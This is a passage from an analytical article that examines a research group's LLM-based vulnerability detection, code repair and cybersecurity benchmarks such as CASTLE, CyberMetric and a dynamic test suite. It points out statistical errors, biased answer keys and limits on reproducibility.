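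The group also compared SecureFalcon with ESBMC on 50 samples from FalconVulnDB, and reported an accuracy of 93.5% for SecureFalcon and 90.0% for ESBMC. Accuracy on 50 samples can only be a multiple of 2%, so 93.5% cannot be the share of samples classified correctly. ESBMC was also at a disadvantage because some of the samples did not compile. ESBMC took two seconds on average and SecureFalcon half a second, so the seven-hour loop is far from typical.

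Ferrag and Debbah later helped apply the same approach to Python. Their SecureQwen, a fine-tuned version of Qwen, finds vulnerabilities with 95% accuracy, according to Debbah in Khalifa University's *AI learns the language of code to outsmart cyber threats*.

### CASTLE: a common test

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Tihanyi, Ferrag, Bisztray and Cordeiro, compared ESBMC with other tools on 250 new C programs. Security experts wrote the programs, which average 42 lines. There are ten for each of 25 CWE types, six with one flaw and four with none.

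A tool earns five points for finding the flaw, plus up to five more if the type is on the list of most dangerous weaknesses. It loses a point for each extra or false report and earns two points for staying silent about a clean program. A perfect score is 1,250, and a tool that never reports anything gets 200. The researchers tested 13 static analysers, which examine code without running it, two formal verification tools and ten LLMs. These are some of the results:

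| Tool | Kind | Correct findings | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 Mini | LLM | 126 | 73 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | LLM | 148 | 166 | 956 |
| GPT-4o | LLM | 136 | 116 | 954 |
| ESBMC | Formal verification | 53 | 32 | 661 |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 45 | 49 | 634 |
| CBMC | Formal verification | 18 | 0 | 536 |
| Falcon 3 (7B) | LLM | 30 | 76 | 521 |
| CodeThreat | Static analyser | 24 | 1,101 | −692 |

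The best LLMs clearly scored highest, but the scoring favoured them. A correct finding earns at least five times as many points as a false alarm loses, and their prompt described roughly how the scoring worked. The counts for the LLMs are also unreliable. GPT-o3 Mini's 126 correct findings and 36 misses add up to 162, although only 150 programs contain a flaw.

ESBMC's recall was only 35%, partly because at least five of the 25 flaw types, including SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, are outside its scope. It could have found at most 120 flaws, and it found 53. ESBMC-AI cannot repair flaws that ESBMC misses. The 32 false alarms are more surprising, because ESBMC backs its reports with counterexamples. The researchers reported some of them to ESBMC's developers as bugs. Each false alarm would make ESBMC-AI prompt an LLM to repair a fault that does not exist. ESBMC's precision was 62%,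 almost the same as GPT-o3 Mini's 63%.

Combining ESBMC with CodeQL raised the score to 814, because the two tools find different flaws. In a preliminary test, the LLMs did worse on longer code. When the researchers merged clean test programs into one program of more than 400 lines, the LLMs raised false alarms, and most could not reliably find a single flaw hidden in it.

SecureFalcon was not among the tools tested, so its results cannot be compared with these. A later small model, *VulnScout-C* (2026), scored 1,068, higher than any LLM in the original study. It flagged 129 of the 150 flawed programs and 23 of the 100 clean ones. This supports the idea that a small specialised model can handle short programs. But CASTLE's programs are fixed and public, and Dubniczky and colleagues warn that developers could tune their tools to them.

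### Newer models without a checker

Models from 2026 find many more flaws but still raise many false alarms. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, had LLMs judge memory safety and related properties without an outside checker. Their system goes through a program function by function. The LLM summarizes what each function does with memory, then uses that summary to judge the functions that call it.

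On 2,786 tasks from the SV-COMP contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 of 1,266 flaws but raised false alarms on 354 of the 1,520 tasks without flaws (23%). GPT-5.4 raised 230 false alarms but missed 165 flaws. CPAchecker, a conventional verification tool, made no mistakes but left 247 tasks undecided. Tasks with linked lists and similar data structures accounted for 251 of Sonnet's 354 false alarms and 246 of CPAchecker's 247 undecided tasks.

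Li and Song also cite Linux kernel maintainers, who say that AI-generated bug reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within about two years. Enough of the reports were correct that the project needed more maintainers.

Results were much worse when models saw only a single function from a real project. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair uses memory after releasing it, and the other is the patched version. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They called both versions vulnerable in 33–44% of the pairs.

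About 60% of the correct verdicts came with invented or uncheckable claims. In one case, Sonnet 5 labeled a Linux function safe with the justification that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. The code it was given could not confirm this. A counterexample from ESBMC would give the model an actual path to the fault, but ESBMC can only check programs that compile, so it would also need the surrounding code.

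## What does CyberMetric measure, and who has used the group's work?

CyberMetric is a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with four options and one correct answer. It comes in versions with 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions. The topics include cryptography, network and cloud security, penetration testing and disaster recovery. A fifth of the questions in the largest version concern guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, and the RFC documents that define how the internet works.

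### How an LLM wrote the questions

Tihanyi and colleagues collected 580 documents with more than 100,000 pages, divided the text into passages, and had GPT-3.5 write ten questions for every 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The final version of the paper calls this retrieval-augmented generation. The term usually means that software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to an LLM, but the paper's first version, from February 2024, describes no search. With or without a search, the model works from supplied text, so it is less likely to invent facts.

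The questions appear to cover less of the collection than its size implies. GPT-3.5 wrote 11,000 questions, which at the stated rate requires 8.8 million tokens of text, or about 88 tokens per page. A page of a technical standard usually has several hundred tokens, so most of the text probably produced no questions.

Falcon-180B, TII's own LLM, then corrected the language and removed irrelevant questions, and people spent about 30 hours removing more. After further cleaning, 10,470 questions remained. The group used GPT-4 to check for wrong answers, and security experts reviewed the roughly 1,620 questions it flagged. Many of these were faulty. Some had two correct options, and a few repeated errors from respected sources. Others were out of date, such as one asking which web server was the most popular, where the source said Apache in 2015 but the answer by 2023 was Nginx. The group corrected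 or removed the faulty questions and then dropped near-duplicates to reach exactly 10,000.

The paper marks the whole dataset as verified and says that experts spent more than 200 hours on it. But in the process it describes, experts check the answers only for flagged questions. Two hundred hours allows about seven minutes per flagged question, but only 69 seconds per question across all 10,470. For most questions, then, the evidence that the answer is right is that GPT-4 found no error in what GPT-3.5 had generated.

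This favours the two OpenAI models. If both make the same mistake, the wrong answer stays in the test and both get credit for it, while a model that answers correctly loses a point. The published scores are consistent with such a bias. An expert panel chose the 80-question set by hand, so its answers should be the most reliable. On the 500-question set, GPT-3.5 scored 0.2 points lower than on the 80-question set and GPT-4 scored 1.3 points lower, while Gemini Pro, Falcon-180B and Zephyr-7B, which had neither written nor screened the answers, scored 4.5 to 5.9 points lower. Five models are too few to prove the bias, and the two GPT-4 scores come from slightly different versions of the model, but anyone comparing OpenAI models with others on CyberMetric should allow for it.

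### People and models on the same 80 questions

Thirty volunteers, from beginners to certified experts, took the 80-question version through an online form. They were supposed to work without help, but two people with no security experience scored 87.5% and 83.75%. Their wrong answers closely matched GPT-3.5's, and both admitted using it. The group excluded them, which left 28 people. The first version of the paper compares them with 14 models, whose scores are averages of four runs:

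| Person or model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 92.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 90.9% |
| Best person | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% |
| Five people with ten or more years' experience (average) | 85.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 82.5% |
| All 19 people with experience (average) | 75.3% |
| Llama 2-13B | 53.8% |
| Nine beginners (average) | 46.5% |
| Dolly V2-12B | 32.5% |

The averages for people come from the individual results in the paper, which itself gives 72.24% for the experienced group.

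The first version concluded from these results that LLMs beat humans "in almost every aspect of cybersecurity". But only three of the 14 models beat the best person, and only seven beat the average person with experience. The paper also gives no human scores by topic, so it cannot show where either side was better. A comparison by topic would have been unreliable anyway, because the 80 questions were spread over nine topics.

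Tihanyi and colleagues presented the final version, which covers 25 models, at an IEEE conference in September 2024. Its claim is more careful, and the data support it much better. They write that the top LLMs were more accurate than humans on these 80 questions, but that highly experienced people still beat small models such as Llama-3-8B and Phi-2.

### What a high score means

One of the 80 questions reads: "According to NIST guidelines, what is a recommended practice for creating a strong password?" At most a quarter of the participants got it right, no better than guessing. The group attributes the difficulty to how recent the guidance is. For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every 30 days, but NIST now advises against this unless there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. Someone who has run secure systems for years could easily miss a question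 like this, while a model trained on the document could get it right without being able to secure a system.

CyberMetric therefore mainly tests recall. Its penetration-testing questions are about attacks but do not require carrying one out. The first version overstates the results when it says they demonstrate LLMs' "advanced analytical prowess". Some models had trouble with the few questions that need calculation. When asked for the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary numbers, Mixtral worked out the correct result, 011111, but attributed it to a different operation and answered 100111.

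CyberMetric's answers have been public since 2024, so later models' training data may include them. Scores also had little room to improve from the start, since GPT-4 missed an average of 3.5 of 80 questions. At that level, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The 10,000-question set reduces this to about 0.2 points, but errors in the answer key could then affect scores more than real differences between good models. CyberMetric is still useful for testing small models on the basics.

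### A test whose questions change

The group acknowledged part of the problem within weeks of the conference. In *Dynamic Intelligence Assessment*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) wrote that CyberMetric and similar tests "no longer allow direct comparison between LLMs" because newer models all do well on them. Their replacement has 150 handwritten templates, 50 for mathematics and 100 for computer science and security. Like the FormAI prompts, each template has parts that change. The researchers generated five versions of each template and gave the resulting 750 questions to 25 models.

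Some tasks require finding a key hidden in an image or a compiled program. Another requires giving a message's SHA3-256 hash, a fixed-length code that is practically impossible to guess. The message includes a ready-made hash and a claim that no calculation is needed. GPT-4o got all five versions wrong.

Models may also answer that they do not know. A correct answer earns one point, a skipped question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses two. The reliability score adds up these points and divides by the number of versions, k:

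$$RS = \frac{\text{correct} - 2 \times \text{wrong}}{k}$$

The researchers also report the share of templates on which a model answered all five versions correctly. This is much stricter than the usual practice of giving credit for at least one success in several attempts:

| Model | Correct | Skipped | Wrong | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 418 | 91 | 241 | 73.3% | 38.7% |
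| o1-mini | 269 | 280 | 201 | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 182 | 70 | 498 | 34.0% | 17.3% |

ChatGPT-4o was the only model that could run code and use the internet, but the paper concludes that o1-mini had better judgement because its reliability score was −26.6 and ChatGPT-4o's was −64. However, the researchers forgot to divide ChatGPT-4o's total by five, which would have made its score −12.8, better than o1-mini's. They also marked 52 of o1-mini's answers wrong because it tried to skip the questions but used the wrong format. Counting those questions as skipped would raise o1-mini's score to −5.8, above ChatGPT-4o's corrected score. The ranking therefore depends on whether a formatting mistake should count as a wrong answer.

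The new test fixes several of CyberMetric's faults. A model cannot pass by memorising fixed answers, people wrote the templates, many tasks require the model to do something, and the best model in 2024 scored far below a perfect score. The templates are public, so developers can still train models on these types of task. The test also has no human comparison, and its scores depend on both security skill and access to tools. A model that cannot run code has almost no chance of computing a hash, however much it knows about cryptography. Current agents routinely run code, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to their abilities.

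### Citations and outside use

Citations are weak evidence of influence here, because the group's members often cite each other. For example, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, gives CyberMetric its own section and repeats the result that the leading models beat humans. Ferrag's surveys have probably brought the group's results to many readers who never saw the original papers. His award as a highly cited researcher covers all his work, so it does not measure the influence of these four projects. Other researchers also cite CyberMetric. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), for example, lists it next to SecBench, another test of security knowledge.

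Reuse of a method or a dataset is better evidence of influence. ReFormAI, from the German chipmaker Infineon, applies FormAI's approach to hardware. It contains 60,000 designs written by LLMs, about 60% of them flawed. That rate is close to the 62% in FormAI's second edition, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because hardware designs and C programs have different kinds of flaws.

The software company Red Hat and developers of security-tuned models have used CyberMetric to evaluate models. Testing the effect of tuning is one of its better uses, because a developer can give a model the same questions before and after the extra training. But the developer has to make sure that the training data did not include the answers.

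### Systems that pair an LLM with ESBMC

Most of the systems that combine an LLM with ESBMC come from Cordeiro's own circle. For example, he and others have used the combination to repair code that implements neural networks. In their 2026 survey of ESBMC, Dantas and colleagues describe SpecVerify, a 2025 collaboration between the University of Manchester and the defence company Lockheed Martin. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate written requirements into properties that a machine can check, and ESBMC to test whether the system satisfies them.

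SpecVerify reached 46.5% accuracy on nine systems, about the same as NASA's CoCoSim tool, but raised fewer false alarms. A mistranslated requirement is a serious risk in this design because ESBMC can then give a correct verdict on the wrong property. The survey's abstract calls the project an industrial deployment, but the main text calls it an initial feasibility demonstration, which fits a test on nine systems much better.

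The survey also claims an industrial deployment of ESBMC at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its evidence is that in April 2026 Cordeiro added verification harnesses, small programs that prepare code for checking, to NVIDIA's OpenSMA project. This shows that ESBMC can be applied to NVIDIA's code, but not that NVIDIA's engineers rely on the results.

Lemur, in which an LLM proposes properties to help a proof, provides stronger evidence that the combination is useful. According to the survey, it solved 25 of 47 hard verification tasks, while ESBMC alone solved one. But Lemur builds on ESBMC, not on the group's repair system. A more recent project, BMC-Agent, divides the work between LLM agents and model checkers in much the same way but uses two other checkers, CBMC and Kani, so the idea does not depend on ESBMC. Dantas and colleagues say their NVIDIA work came three to four weeks before BMC-Agent.

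The closest link to a government is a grant from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which funded a project on automated code repair in 2023–2024. The survey connects the project to ESBMC-AI but does not report that GCHQ has used the system. None of these examples shows a government or a leading AI developer relying on FormAI, ESBMC-AI, SecureFalcon or CyberMetric for its own decisions.

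### A theory of repair loops

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, try to predict how long a loop between an LLM and a verifier will run. They cite ESBMC-AI as an example of such a loop. Two of them, Cordeiro and Youcheng Sun, co-wrote the ESBMC-AI paper, but the theory does not use ESBMC-AI's repair results or model its particular steps.

It assumes four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding facts about its loops, and solving the resulting formulas. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability, δ, and a failure means trying that stage again. The probability that a stage takes exactly k attempts is then

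$$P(M = k) = (1-\delta)^{k-1}\delta$$

Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. If half of all attempts succeed, the loop takes eight on average.

The paper says that more than 90,000 trials confirmed this. In those trials, a program drew random numbers from the distribution above and added them up, without running an LLM or a verifier, so the average had to come out close to 4/δ. For δ = 0.5 it was 8.012. The paper also calls 4/δ an upper bound and derives an exact value of 4/δ − 3, which would be five attempts for δ = 0.5, but the simulation contradicts that value.

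The theory needs evidence that real attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. ESBMC-AI's results, such as the arrays that its LLM enlarged by only one, give some reason for doubt. For addition overflows, a second attempt as successful as the first would have brought the total repaired to 92%, but the actual total was 88%. With only 73 cases, that gap is too small to settle the matter, though it is what one would expect if the hardest cases remain after the first round. The theory also guarantees eventual success only if δ is above zero; if the LLM cannot fix a bug at all, the loop never finishes.

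### Can others reproduce the work?

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers for obstacles to reproduction, such as missing code or unspecified software versions. Only 13.3% had none. The sample includes FormAI and ESBMC-AI, but the researchers chose not to name individual papers, so the article doesn't include their results for either one. Their detailed data are public.

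Of the 272 papers from 2023, which include FormAI and ESBMC-AI, 44% had missing or incomplete code or other problems that would prevent someone from running the experiments. Even among the 34 papers from 2025 with official badges for shared research materials, half failed to specify versions properly.

FormAI is easier to check than many studies that use a commercial LLM. Anyone can rerun ESBMC on its published programs, even though they can't regenerate exactly the same ones with GPT-3.5. ESBMC-AI's comparison of repairs with and without the checker's output is harder to reproduce, because the paper leaves out much about the runs without that output.
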